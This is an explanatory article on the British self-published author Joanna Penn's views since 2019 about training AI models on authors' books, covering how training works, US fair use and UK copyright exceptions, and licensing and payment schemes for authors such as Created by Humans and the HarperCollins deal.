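# Joanna Penn on AI training data, copyright and licensing for authors

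## Joanna Penn and the copyright questions raised by AI training

Joanna Penn is a British author and podcaster who publishes her own books. Since 2019 she has argued that authors should use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work and should earn something when a company trains AI on their books. Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of text. These collections have included books still in copyright, some of them from pirate websites, and authors and publishers have sued, mostly in the US. Many of the writers who object to the training also don't want to use the tools, but Penn likes the tools and wants her own books in the training data, preferably under a license.

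### Penn's career and interests

Penn worked as an IT consultant for thirteen years, for firms including Accenture and Capgemini, before she began writing full-time in September 2011. She said on her podcast, The Creative Penn, that part of the job was to study how a business ran and then redesign it around new software. She often takes much the same approach when she writes about publishing.

Joanna Penn self-published her first nonfiction book in 2008, sold almost no copies, and started her podcast, The Creative Penn, the following year. Since 2011 she has also written thrillers as J.F. Penn. She says on her website that she has sold more than a million books and that the podcast has had more than 10 million downloads. She traces her interest in AI to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In 2019 she published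 a long forecast for authors. In November 2020 she launched a short book, *Artificial Intelligence, Blockchain, and Virtual Worlds*, with an episode of The Creative Penn (2020).

In 2020 Penn also worked with Orna Ross on submissions about AI and copyright to the UK government and the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Ross, a novelist and poet, founded the Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi), a membership body for people who self-publish. ALLi's guidelines on AI, updated in July 2023, list Penn as its Enterprise and AI Advisor, and she and Ross were still recording together in 2026, for ALLi's *Three Trends for 2026*. Penn, who has no legal training, told listeners to The Creative Penn in December 2020, "I am not a copyright lawyer," and offered her proposals as ideas for discussion.

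Penn's position as her own publisher bears on her views. She controls the rights to most of her work and can license it directly, though she has sold some translation rights to publishers abroad. An author with a traditional publisher may not have that choice. Kathryn Goldman, a US copyright and trademark attorney, told Penn in a March 2023 interview on The Creative Penn that some existing contracts probably already let the publisher use a book to train AI.

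Penn, who runs her company alone, also depends on AI tools. For a 2023 short story, *With a Demon's Eye*, she made the cover with the image generator Midjourney and wrote some of the text with help from ChatGPT and Sudowrite, a writing program for novelists. In *2026 Trends and Predictions for Indie Authors and Book Publishing*, Penn (2026) described using an AI clone of her voice to narrate two audiobooks in 2025. In May 2026 she told listeners to The Creative Penn (2026) that her favorite model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. A court order that shut down one of these products could therefore hurt her. She raised a related concern in the Goldman interview, asking whether anyone could come after her retroactively for having used a tool that a court later shut down.

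Penn also earns money by teaching authors about AI. She charges what she calls premium rates as a speaker and lists AI for authors first among her topics. She has sold tickets to AI webinars, such as the September 2025 session in *Live Events With Joanna Penn*, and now shares most of her AI material with paying supporters on Patreon. The December 2020 episode on copyright ended with an invitation to hire her as a speaker or consultant in the field.

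She is open about all of this, and her books include a statement of which AI tools she used. Her circumstances don't make her arguments wrong, but they do make her an unusual author to generalize from. A novelist who has signed away the relevant rights and doesn't want to write with AI gets much less from the bargain Penn favors.

### How a book becomes training data

To train a model on a 90,000-word thriller, an AI company first has to get a copy. It might buy a printed book and scan it, license a file from the publisher, or download one from a shadow library, a website such as Library Genesis (LibGen) that distributes books without the rights-holders' permission. Staff then clean up the text and add it to the training data, along with a vast number of other documents.

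Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the thriller contains roughly 120,000 tokens.

The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given a run of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the thriller has the words "she opened the tomb and found it" followed by "empty", and the model gives "empty" a probability of 2%. The training program computes an error score, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9. It then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the score. If the probability of "empty" rises to 3%, the score falls to about 3.5. The program repeats this across the whole collection. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, the thriller would account for about one part in 80 million.

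A company can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of texts, such as one author's novels. A single book has far more influence on the model in fine-tuning than in the initial training.

Penn said in 2020 that the AI "trains itself". That is fair in the sense that nobody writes rules of grammar or plot for it, but people pick the books and decide how to acquire them. Her 2019 forecast on The Creative Penn was better on this point because it stressed the choice of training data and objective.

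Although the finished model does not normally contain the thriller as a file that someone could open or delete, it can reproduce passages from some of the texts in its training data. Alicia Wright, an intellectual property lawyer at a technology company who also writes fiction, played this down in a January 2025 interview on The Creative Penn. Wright argued that a model does not lift even phrases from existing work because it produces one token at a time.

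The description is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can come to assign each successive token a probability close to 100%, and can then reproduce the passage word for word, one token at a time. The risk is greatest for famous, much-copied text and much smaller for a thriller that appears once. Wright partly allowed for this possibility later in the same interview, when she advised authors to put a limit in any license on how much of a book can appear in an output.

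### Four legal questions

Penn opened the legal part of that interview with an objection she often hears from authors, that AI companies stole their work. That complaint raises at least four separate questions, and a company can win on one and lose on another.

One question is whether the company obtained its copy lawfully. In The Briefing's *Anthropic Settles AI Training Case for $1.5 Billion* (2025), the lawyers Scott Hervey and Matt Sugarman discussed a US court's finding that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use (the US defense explained below), even though training on those same works was. Paying for a copy may not settle the matter. Goldman pointed out that an ebook buyer gets a license with terms attached, and she suggested that self-publishers add a ban on AI training to the copyright page, though she said only that such a ban "might be enforceable".

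Another question is whether the law permits the training. Even a company that owns a legitimate copy makes further copies during training, and the right to make copies is the core of copyright, so the company needs either permission or a legal exception.

Whether a given output infringes is a separate question. Goldman's test first asks whether the AI company had access to the original, then whether the two works are substantially similar, either in their expression or in their structure, sequence and organization. Style by itself is not protected, so a new horror novel that merely sounds like Stephen King would generally not infringe. Penn raised a harder case, in which someone pastes her short story into GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model, and asks for the same story with a different setting and a main character of another name and gender. Goldman was not sure whether the result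 would infringe. A judge or jury would have to decide each such dispute separately, and she doubted that most independent authors could afford to sue.

The last question is who owns what the model produces. US copyright requires a human author, so the US Copyright Office protected the text and layout of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with AI-generated pictures, but not the individual pictures. In the UK, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work's creation as its author. Under either country's law, owning the copyright in a book doesn't establish that the model used to make it was lawfully trained. Goldman thought it would be very hard in practice to extend a ruling against Midjourney to people who had sold work made with it.

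Even specialists mix up these questions. When Penn asked whether training a model is fair use, Goldman answered by comparing the original work with the output, which is the test for an infringing output. The answer was understandable in March 2023, when no US court had ruled on training a generative model. In the Anthropic case, the court later judged the training as a separate use.

### Fair use and the UK's narrower exceptions

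Fair use is a defense in US law for copying a protected work in a way that would otherwise infringe copyright. Judges decide it case by case, weighing four factors together.

Courts look first at the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative. A transformative use gives the copied material a new purpose or character. AI companies have their strongest argument here, because people buy a thriller to read it, while AI companies copy it to adjust a model. But the argument has limits. In May 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, that adding new meaning is not enough by itself when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original.

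The second factor, the nature of the copied work, tends to favor novelists because the law protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing. The third is how much of the work the copier took. Training usually copies the entire book, although US courts have sometimes accepted complete copying where the new purpose required it. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, which can include sales lost to substitutes and, more contentiously, fees the author might have earned by licensing the book for training.

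Wright told Penn she felt "pretty confident" that training is fair use. She discussed only transformative use out of the four fair use factors, so her case was incomplete, particularly for fiction.

The UK has no open-ended defense of this kind. Parliament has listed the purposes for which people may copy without permission, such as criticism, news reporting, quotation, parody and private study, and most of these also require the copying to be fair. The exception closest to covering AI training, in force since 2014, allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company training a commercial chatbot in Britain would struggle to qualify. Penn noted in January 2025 that the government was considering a wider exception. The stricter UK rules do not always protect British authors, though, because courts generally apply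 the law of the country where the copying took place. If a company copied a British novel in California, the legality of that copying depends on US fair use.

### Penn's statements since 2019

Most of Penn's comments on AI training come from her podcast, often from conversations with guests who hold firm views. Dates are recording dates where the transcript includes one, and publication dates otherwise.

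- July 1, 2019: a solo episode and article forecasting nine ways in which AI would disrupt publishing. Ross interviewed Penn about it soon afterwards.
- January 27, 2020: an interview on The Creative Penn (2020) with the copyright scholar Rebecca Giblin, mainly about authors' contracts and income.
- December 2, 2020: The Creative Penn's *Copyright Law And Blockchain For Authors And Publishers* (2020), a solo episode based on the new book.
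- Mid-November 2022: an interview on technology and creativity, which The Creative Penn (2022) released on December 9.
- January 26, 2023: the introduction to an episode of The Creative Penn (2023), after three artists and the picture agency Getty Images had sued makers of AI image generators.
- March 17, 2023: the interview with Goldman, in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4.
- July 2023: an update of the 2019 forecast, which The Creative Penn lists among its AI resources.
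- Mid-January 2025: the interview with Wright, just after the launch of Created by Humans, a company that helps authors license books for AI training.
- January 5, 2026: Penn's annual predictions for independent authors, with a section on AI-powered search.
- May 8, 2026: an interview with Nadim Sadek, founder of the AI book-marketing company Shimmr, who brought up the copyright dispute.

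## Is it fair to train AI on authors' books?

Penn has wanted both AI training and payment for authors from the start, but over the years she has become less willing to see training delayed because authors haven't been paid.

### A new novel in Stephen King's voice

In her July 2019 forecast on The Creative Penn, Penn imagined giving an AI everything Stephen King had published and asking it for a bestselling horror novel. The book would have King's voice without repeating any of his sentences. Penn wasn't sure who would own it, but she objected on ethical grounds, saying, "Personally, I think this is a form of plagiarism." She wanted King to get a reward and keep writing. She conceded that many people don't share her scruples, and that "ethics are not legality anyway."

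Plagiarism usually means passing off someone else's words or ideas as your own, so it's a slightly odd charge against a book with no copied sentences. Penn's reason was that the method "uses Stephen King's hard work to train an AI for my own purposes." That is an objection to the training, and it would apply even if the novel didn't sound like any particular author. In the same passage, she suggested training on Amazon's thousand bestselling horror novels instead. If it's wrong to use King's work without paying him, it's hard to see why using many authors' work without paying them would be better.

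Penn didn't pursue this. A few paragraphs later she happily imagined a model made of 30% King, 30% Dan Brown and 40% J.F. Penn. Perhaps she assumed everyone would have agreed to it, since she also said that if she were King, she would look to license the backlist straight away.

The copyright scholar Rebecca Giblin discussed the King example in her January 2020 interview on The Creative Penn. She argued that if the imitation were good enough and cheap enough for readers to buy it instead of King's own work, he would need a right to payment and a right to veto the use. She found it "much trickier" to say what should happen with a model trained on every novel ever written, because it wouldn't copy any one author's voice and nobody could easily work out what a single book had contributed.

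Penn replied that each book in a collection of, say, 100,000 could earn a micro-payment whenever someone used it in a later work. That would pay authors without giving them a veto, so anyone willing to pay the fee could publish imitation King novels even if he objected.

She then compared the model with her own mind, which King, Brown and John Connolly have all influenced in proportions she couldn't name. The comparison is hard to reconcile with her demand for payment, because novelists don't owe their influences anything beyond the price of the book. To defend the demand, she needs a relevant difference between a person who reads and a company that trains a model, and Giblin's point about substitution suggests one. A person who has read all of King still needs months to write one imitation, while a model can produce as many as people ask for.

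### The argument from bias

By December 2020 Penn had a more public-spirited case for training. Publishers had been promising more diversity since the murder of George Floyd that May, and she argued on The Creative Penn that AI models needed it too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train their models only on books that are out of copyright, "at least officially."
2. Most of those books are by "dead, white, male, wealthy, Christian, western, and English-language authors," and the prose is dated.
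3. A model that learns from narrow, dated writing will produce more of it and perpetuate the prejudices in it.
4. Developers must therefore train on books in copyright as well, and should do so under license, so that the authors earn something.

The claim about out-of-copyright books was already wrong. In its May 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model behind the writing tools Penn later used, OpenAI reported that about 60% of the training mix came from a broad crawl of the web. The rest came from Wikipedia, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and two book collections that OpenAI identified only as Books1 and Books2. Most writing on the web is recent and in copyright.

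The claim fails for books too. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both from 2018, learned partly from BookCorpus, a collection of thousands of self-published novels that researchers had gathered from the web. Both companies disclosed their use of the collection in their papers, and *The Guardian* had reported on Google's use of it in 2016. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent, who published a datasheet for BookCorpus in 2021, concluded that it probably violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books. They also found that it contained far too much romance to represent books in general. So developers trained some of the best-known models of the day on the work of living, self-published novelists much like Penn's listeners, without permission.

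The rest of the argument is stronger, though newer text doesn't remove bias by itself. GPT-3 was trained mostly on modern writing, yet when OpenAI's researchers tested it on 388 occupations, they found that it associated 83% of them more with men than with women. A developer who wants a less prejudiced model has to choose books with that in mind. Licensing might help by adding authors who are underrepresented on the web, but it might equally favor whoever has the largest catalog to sell.

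Penn's argument about bias also doesn't show that companies should license books. If models need books in copyright to be less prejudiced, they need them whether or not anyone pays, and a company could use her reasoning to defend taking the books without asking. Her case for payment has to rest on something else, presumably the thought about King's hard work. She also warned that if authors held their books back, governments might change copyright law and force the matter. That may be a good reason to negotiate early, but it doesn't make the training fair.

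Two years later, in November 2022, Penn no longer believed the official account of the training data. She told Charlene Putney, co-creator of LAIKA, a program that fine-tuned GPT-2 on a user's own writing, "I just don't think we can say they are all out of copyright." She was referring to the data behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and Midjourney, and she asked what to do about creators who were getting nothing. Later in the conversation, she said the data behind Midjourney, which she was using every day at the time, was "very clearly in copyright."

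Penn didn't want to "legislate these tools out of existence," partly because she thought the developers would move somewhere friendlier. Putney, who did want writers to get paid, compared resistance to AI with horseshoe makers complaining about the car. The comparison leaves out what Penn had just asked about, because the models depend on the work of the people complaining, whereas nobody needed horseshoes to build a car.

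### Where Penn draws the line

Penn wouldn't give up AI tools, so she worked out rules for using them. She said in January 2023 that she used Sudowrite to improve the sensory description in her stories but would never ask it to rewrite a passage in the style of Stephen King. She edited any text it generated to fit her own voice, then ran it through a plagiarism checker. She put one Midjourney picture through Google's image search to check that it didn't resemble someone else's art. She also included a statement of AI use in her books.

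That May, in *The AI-Assisted Artisan Author With Joanna Penn*, Penn advised authors to keep other writers' and artists' names out of their prompts, because using them "crosses an ethical line (in my opinion)" and makes plagiarism more likely. She did not object to imitation that the artist had agreed to. The same article mentions the musician Grimes, who had invited anyone to make songs with an AI copy of her voice in return for half the royalties.

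These rules are sensible, but they don't fully address her 2019 objection. A plagiarism checker looks for matching words, so the imaginary King novel would pass because it contains no copied sentences. That leaves mainly the ban on names to prevent such a book, and a user could easily get around it by asking for a novel about a murderous clown in small-town Maine without naming King.

The rules also apply only to the person typing the prompt. An author can follow them all while using a model whose developer took thousands of novels without asking. Penn treated that as a matter of individual conscience, and suggested that anyone worried about Midjourney's data try Adobe Firefly, an image generator that Adobe had trained on work it had the rights to. Her position is partly reasonable, because authors control their own prompts and can't change what a company did three years earlier. But they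 do choose which tools they pay for, and for images, at least, Firefly was already an alternative.

Penn has since described her use of AI tools more cautiously. In a later reader comment on The New Publishing Standard, she corrected an article that described her as praising AI "in writing." She wrote that she uses it for brainstorming, research, covers and editing, "but not for writing publishable words." If she holds to that, her own books are unlikely to imitate other writers' work through AI, but this doesn't help the writers whose books were used to train it.

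### "Original sin"

In January 2025, Penn asked the lawyer Alicia Wright on The Creative Penn about the charge that training AI on authors' books is theft. Wright took "stolen" to mean taken illegally, so she considered whether training infringes copyright. She said it was probably fair use and therefore not theft, and that it was at least too early to call it theft while the cases were open. A US judge in the Anthropic case later agreed that training on legally acquired books was fair use, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*.

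An author who says "they stole my work" may well mean something the law doesn't cover. Penn had distinguished ethics from legality in 2019, but she didn't press the point here. She and Wright largely agreed. Wright hoped that more writers would license their books if the law required it, and didn't want their objections to slow the technology down. Penn said that "we both want our data in the models."

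Some people believed that OpenAI had built its o1 model partly to write synthetic data for training its next model, o3. Penn said that if this worked, AI companies wouldn't even need to take authors' work, "although I guess the original sin, as such, may still stand. I don't know."

Penn has a degree in theology, and the phrase fits rather well, because in Christian doctrine people inherit original sin without having committed it. A model trained entirely on synthetic text might never have processed a novel, but its fluency would come from an earlier model that had. If the earlier model's developer wronged the novelists, using that model to write new training data doesn't remedy that. It also makes it harder to tell what each book contributed, and therefore whom to pay. Wright replied that she was excited about synthetic data, and the conversation moved on to search.

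### Does AI search need the whole book?

Penn's most practical reason for wanting her books in the models is that readers have started asking chatbots what to read. She feared that authors who aren't in the models "just won't be found." She told Wright that she would ask ChatGPT for ten action-adventure thrillers with a female protagonist, then ask why it had left out a book by J.F. Penn, "almost trying to train it."

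Readers do seem to be turning to AI. Thomas Umstattd Jr., another guest on The Creative Penn, tested how different models recommend books and concluded that people were already taking their big questions to AI rather than Google. But that doesn't mean a company has to train on Penn's novels before its chatbot can recommend them.

A chatbot may know of a thriller from its training, mostly because many web pages mention the title. The novel's text, as one book among millions, adds very little. Many chatbots can also search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. For that, a good description, some reviews and a shop page are usually enough. Penn partly made this point when Wright asked what she meant, explaining that the model "can look at Goodreads, or it can look at Amazon." Correcting ChatGPT in conversation doesn't immediately change the model, although OpenAI may use some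 conversations in later training.

Penn's advice in January 2026 also didn't require authors to let a model train on any part of their books. She told them to write fuller, more conversational book descriptions and website pages, and to check what ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode bring up for their names. Her own searches turned up her online shops, website, podcast and social media pages, but no links to Amazon.

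A book's full text could help with unusual requests. In 2019 Penn wanted software to match books to readers by emotional effect, or to find something as specific as a thriller set in Rome whose heroine loves fast cars and Renaissance art. A blurb might not mention the cars. With the author's permission, a shop or search company could index the whole book for this purpose without using it to train a model that writes fiction.

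Penn also predicted that by the end of 2026 some authors and publishers would be paying for AI traffic "rather than blocking and protesting them." Authors can allow AI search on their websites and still block crawlers that collect training data. OpenAI, for example, uses a separate crawler for each purpose, and a website can admit one and refuse the other. Fear of becoming invisible is therefore a good reason to be open to AI search, but only a weak reason to let AI companies train on a novel.

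### Permission, and how typical Penn is

In July 2023 the Authors Guild, the largest professional organization for writers in the US, sent an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. It asked them to get authors' consent to use their work, to pay for past and continuing use, and to pay again when a model draws on that work in its output, even if the output is legal. In August 2026 TechRadar quoted the Guild in the headline *'Unlicensed, unrestricted AI training could destroy the ecosystem for books'*. The fear expressed there is that even a model that doesn't imitate particular authors, such as Stephen King, could flood the market with cheap books and leave fewer people able to make a living by writing new ones.

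The Guild isn't against AI licensing, and was a partner in the launch of Created by Humans, the licensing company that Penn discussed with Wright. The Guild and Penn disagree mainly about the period before AI companies pay for licenses. The Guild thinks the companies should have asked permission before training, while Penn would like them to pay but uses and recommends their products even though they don't.

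Most of the hostility Penn has described concerns issues other than training data. The angry messages she mentioned in November 2022 accused her of promoting a technology that would destroy writers. When a commenter on that episode linked to a complaint by the editor Neil Clarke, she replied that people should distinguish spammers and plagiarists from "genuine writers" who use AI to help them. That is a fair answer about how people use the tools, but it doesn't address the use of authors' books to train them.

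ALLi's 2026 survey suggests that Penn uses AI more than most independent authors do. Indie Author Magazine's *Why Every Indie Author Needs an AI Policy* (2026) reports that 48% of the more than 1,200 members who responded called themselves "AI-minimal," meaning that they use no generative AI or only what comes built into ordinary software. Another 16% use AI only for publishing tasks, 24% use it for selected writing and publishing tasks, and 5% use it throughout, including to generate text. Penn belongs with the 24%, or with the 5% if we go by her 2023 short story. These figures are about using AI, though, and an author who never uses ChatGPT might still accept a license fee.

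Surveys suggest that many writers share Penn's wish to be paid for AI training, but few share her eagerness to be included in it. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 93% of novelists would "probably" or "definitely" opt out of training if the law let them. Among all literary creatives, 86% preferred a system in which companies ask first and pay.

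The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers when people copy their work, received survey responses from 13,574 members. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reported that they were not necessarily opposed to training if they gave permission (91%), received fair pay (96%) and got credit (87%). Their view is fairly close to Penn's, but they already receive money through collective licenses and may be unusually comfortable with the idea.

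Australian writers were much less willing. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, found that the vast majority of the authors and illustrators they surveyed would refuse consent even if they were paid. Penn's licensing proposals are voluntary, so those authors could stay out, but that protects them only if companies need a license to train on their work.

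## Licensing books for training and paying their authors

Penn set out her plan for paying authors in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. She told listeners to The Creative Penn that there seemed to be no license for training a text-generating model on books in copyright, and she sketched one:

1. An author gathers the books she controls into a dataset. Penn called hers JFPennData2020 and imagined putting all her J.F. Penn novels and short stories into it.
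2. Authors who have too few words of their own pool their books. Her example was IndieThrillerWriters2020.
3. An AI company licenses the dataset for a one-off fee or, as Penn preferred, for micro-payments, which are very small automatic payments out of whatever people later earn from books and products made with the model.
4. Each author's share follows the number of words she contributed, so 1% of the words earns 1% of the money.
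5. A smart contract splits each payment and sends it out. This is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers and designed so that nobody can easily alter past entries.

The same contract could pay an author's heirs after her death, or give a share of the money to her editor and cover designer. Penn thought traditional publishers could use a similar model.

### What the plan would pay

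As a hypothetical example, suppose Penn and 99 other thriller writers each contribute a million words of fiction to a dataset. Penn's share is 1% of the 100 million words, so if a model trained on the dataset earns the authors £50,000, she gets £500.

If the same million words went into a general chatbot's trillion-word training data, her share would be 0.0001%, and she would receive £1,000 of a £1 billion payment to authors. She would earn only twice as much even though the total payment is 20,000 times larger.

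Pooling helps because a large AI company is unlikely to negotiate over a million words, but 100 million words of thrillers might be worth a contract. Pooling doesn't change the rate per word, though. The hundred writers would together account for 0.01% of the trillion-word corpus and receive £100,000, which is still £1,000 each. To earn more, they'd have to bargain together for a better rate.

Penn didn't say how much of the income would be shared among contributors. She wrote that she would receive 1% "of the books or products generated downstream," but if every contributor got their percentage of that income, the shares would add up to all of it, leaving nothing for the AI company or the writer of the new book. The percentages must therefore apply to some agreed royalty. Whether that royalty is 1% or 20% of income matters much more to authors than the formula for dividing it.

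### Counting words

Word counts are easy to check, but they don't measure how much a book has influenced a model. Giblin had raised this difficulty with Penn in January 2020. A direct test would train the model twice, with and without the book, and compare the results. But a large model costs millions of dollars to train, and the effect of one thriller would probably be too small to distinguish from random differences between the two runs.

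Penn conceded to Giblin on The Creative Penn that this kind of tracking was "impossible right now" but hoped blockchain might eventually do it, which seems unlikely.

A blockchain stores what people enter into it, and it can't inspect a model or detect that a novelist has used one. Under Penn's plan, she might owe tiny sums to thousands of authors for her own partly AI-written story, *With a Demon's Eye*, and anyone collecting the money would have to rely on her author's note to know that she had used AI.

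Paying by the word also rewards length. Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, divides a monthly fund among authors by pages read, and some padded their books to collect more.

Penn also suggested that a pool of authors might use its books to create synthetic data and license that too, which opens a bigger loophole. A group paid by the word could have a model quickly generate a billion words and take most of the money that would otherwise go to people who had only written novels. A workable contract would have to exclude synthetic text or set a separate payment for it.

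### LAIKA's shared brains

Licensing books for training and paying their authors makes more sense for a small model with a known set of contributors. In November 2022 Penn discussed such a model with Charlene Putney of LAIKA, which fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 for each writer. Putney called each copy a "brain" and needed at least 10,000 words to make it. LAIKA also offered brains based on authors whose work was long out of copyright, including Jane Austen and Marcus Aurelius.

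Penn had already tried a model trained on her own writing and said she was "kind of bored by my own brain." Putney wanted to let rights-holders rent out models trained on their writing. For example, the estate of the thriller writer Robert Ludlum could supply his books, and users who wanted to write like him would pay a small fee, almost all of which would go to the estate.

Penn recognized the idea as her own and proposed an action-adventure brain made from her friends' books as well as hers. She didn't think she had written enough to give a model much breadth, and doubted that even Stephen King had. She conceded that the scheme "wouldn't need to be blockchain," which she had liked mainly as a way to split small payments without many separate contracts.

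The accounting is much easier here than in a general chatbot. Users choose the thriller brain and pay for it directly, so nobody has to trace its influence through the books they later write. Twenty friends could agree to equal shares. Imitated authors would also choose whether to take part and earn money if they did, which would give them the veto and the payment that Giblin thought King should have.

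The licensing plan wouldn't pay the people who wrote the many web pages OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 before LAIKA added anyone's novels. Putney thought of that earlier training as little more than grammar. She hoped to start licensing within three months, but a listener later commented under the episode that LAIKA had closed.

### Registering books on a blockchain

Penn created her first NFTs, blockchain tokens that record who owns a digital item, in March 2022, according to The Creative Penn's *Web 3, Blockchain, NFTs, and Metaverse*. A year later she told Kathryn Goldman on The Creative Penn that generative AI might finally create the need for blockchain. She would upload each finished book to a copyright blockchain before publishing it anywhere else, receive an ID for it, and license the book for AI training in return for micro-payments.

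Goldman liked the idea of an international register, but she had seen automatic payment fail with NFTs. They were supposed to guarantee artists a royalty on every resale. After cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, marketplaces began letting buyers avoid paying it.

Penn replied that "all blockchains are not equal" and compared the technology to the internet of 1997. She hoped the crash would drive out speculators and leave people who were building something useful. She may be right about the technology, but the royalties failed largely because they depended on marketplaces choosing to collect them. An AI license has the same weakness, because the AI company has to report what it earned and hand over the authors' share before any software can divide the money.

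Goldman also warned that a register containing the full text of every book would help anyone who wanted to scrape it. Penn called that "a really good point." A fairly simple remedy is to register a fingerprint of the book and keep the text elsewhere. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which Penn had mentioned in 2020, works this way. Software calculates the code from the file, so anyone with the same file gets the same code, and similar files get similar codes. But a fingerprint doesn't prove who wrote the book or stop anyone from copying it.

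Registration also doesn't make anyone pay. Penn said that about 13 websites would republish the podcast episode without permission as soon as it went up. She said she'd be happy for them to use it if they made a micro-payment. Goldman reminded her that some people don't care about fairness.

### Who holds the right to license a book

Penn's plan assumes that authors control their rights, as she mostly does. In November 2020, she described on The Creative Penn what might happen when they don't. A romance publisher that owned tens of thousands of novels written to a template could train a model on them, generate new novels, and pay people to edit the results. Penn said she'd be looking at this if she ran such a company, and that as far as she knew "there is nothing legally preventing this from happening right now."

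Giblin had already given Penn a reason to doubt that. Giblin had studied contracts in the archive of the Australian Society of Authors, and when Penn raised a similar example that January, Giblin couldn't think of any contract that would permit this use unless the publisher had taken the whole copyright. Otherwise the author might well have kept the right, and the publisher would need permission or a legal exception.

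Goldman took the opposite view of some existing contracts in 2023, and Penn agreed: "I absolutely think that, completely. And they will, why wouldn't they?" When Goldman suggested that a publisher might not want to imitate authors who were making it money, Penn pointed to the estates of dead authors.

The two lawyers may both be right, because the answer depends on the contract's wording. Penn has seen authors sign away all languages, territories and formats "existing, and to be invented," for the full term of copyright. Even that wording may not cover AI training, because a trained model isn't obviously a format of the book. Some publishers rely instead on clauses that let them license "other" digital uses. The Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Created by Humans AI Licensing Platform* rejects the view that such clauses cover AI training in most trade contracts, but accepts that a few contracts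 may grant the right. The Guild isn't neutral, since it represents authors, but publishers have an equally obvious interest in their own reading.

By March 2023 the Guild had added a clause to its model contract that forbids AI training. Goldman expected publishers to resist the clause and pointed out that it binds only the publisher. An AI company that downloads the book from a pirate website isn't a party to the contract.

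### The market that emerged

In November 2024, HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest US trade publishers to announce a training deal. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that the deal would last three years and pay $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. Authors had to opt in, and their $2,500 didn't count against royalties. The AI company agreed to limit word-for-word output and not to train on pirated books. Alabama Public Radio's *Major authors hope new AI licensing site will help them keep control* (2025) identified the company as Microsoft and said the deal covered nonfiction, so Penn's thrillers wouldn't have qualified even if HarperCollins had published them.

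For an 80,000-word book, $2,500 is about three cents a word, far more than the fraction of a penny in the trillion-word example above. But Microsoft was buying selected books, and at $5,000 for every 80,000 words, a trillion words would cost more than $60 billion. WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* puts the Anthropic settlement at roughly $3,100 per title, but that isn't a useful comparison because the money compensates for past copying and is not a license fee.

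The Authors Guild objects to the equal split. Its *AI Licensing* recommends that the author receive 75% or 80% when a publisher takes part in a training-only license.

Created by Humans, which launched in January 2025, is closer to what Penn had in mind. It is open to self-published authors and doesn't require exclusive rights. Authors choose which books to offer and whether to allow training or only "reference," in which a model looks things up in the book while answering a question. The company negotiates with AI developers and keeps 20% of the proceeds.

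Created by Humans said in its launch statement that authors would decide "at what price" AI companies could use their work. According to the Guild's FAQ, authors can't set a price, but they can turn a deal down. They have seven days to do so, after which the license takes effect even if they missed the notice. They can't withdraw a book while its license lasts, and some training licenses last for the full term of copyright.

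It's also unclear how often a developer would have to pay. Jane Friedman, who writes a newsletter on the publishing business, reported at the launch that each training license would cover a single model, and Fortune (2025) quoted the company saying the same. That would give authors repeat income as developers replace their models. But the definition in the authors' agreement, as the Guild quotes it, covers "one or more Trained Models," so an author would have to check the terms of each deal.

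Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off* reported that founder Trip Adler expected to pay hundreds to thousands of dollars per deal, in proportion to a book's sales. Like Penn's word count, sales don't measure a book's influence on a model. Paying by sales favors bestsellers, while Penn's word count favors authors with long backlists, and a new writer with one short novel does badly under both.

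In the UK, the closest equivalent to IndieThrillerWriters2020 is a collective license for generative AI, which three established organizations, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), the Copyright Licensing Agency and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), announced in April 2025. ALPSP (2025), a publishers' association, described it as an opportunity for rights-holders who can't negotiate their own deals. The three organizations hoped to launch it by that autumn, but publishers couldn't begin signing up until March 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reported that AI companies would pay a fee for access to an online store of texts, and that publishers of any size could join, so Penn's company could presumably apply.

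Participation is voluntary, as the law firm Wiggin noted. In the ALCS survey that Publishers Weekly covered, about 81% of writers said they would welcome a collective license. These organizations already collect and distribute photocopying fees without using a blockchain or knowing exactly who copied every page.

Amlet, a newer service, takes up Penn's idea of registration. Writer's Fun Zone's *AI Content Licensing for Authors* (2026) describes it as a platform where authors attach machine-readable information to their books to tell AI companies whether they may use the books and that the author expects payment. The platform uses the International Standard Content Code (ISCC).

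None of this gives most authors a steady income. The National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* quotes the economist Michael D. Smith as saying that licensing agreements had grown from a handful in early 2023 to hundreds in 2026. Large companies have made most of the money. The academic publisher Wiley earned $49 million from AI deals in its 2026 fiscal year, according to a Publishers Weekly report excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR, in the story that WNYC carried, that "licensing deals are still rare" because the big AI companies are all in court over training.

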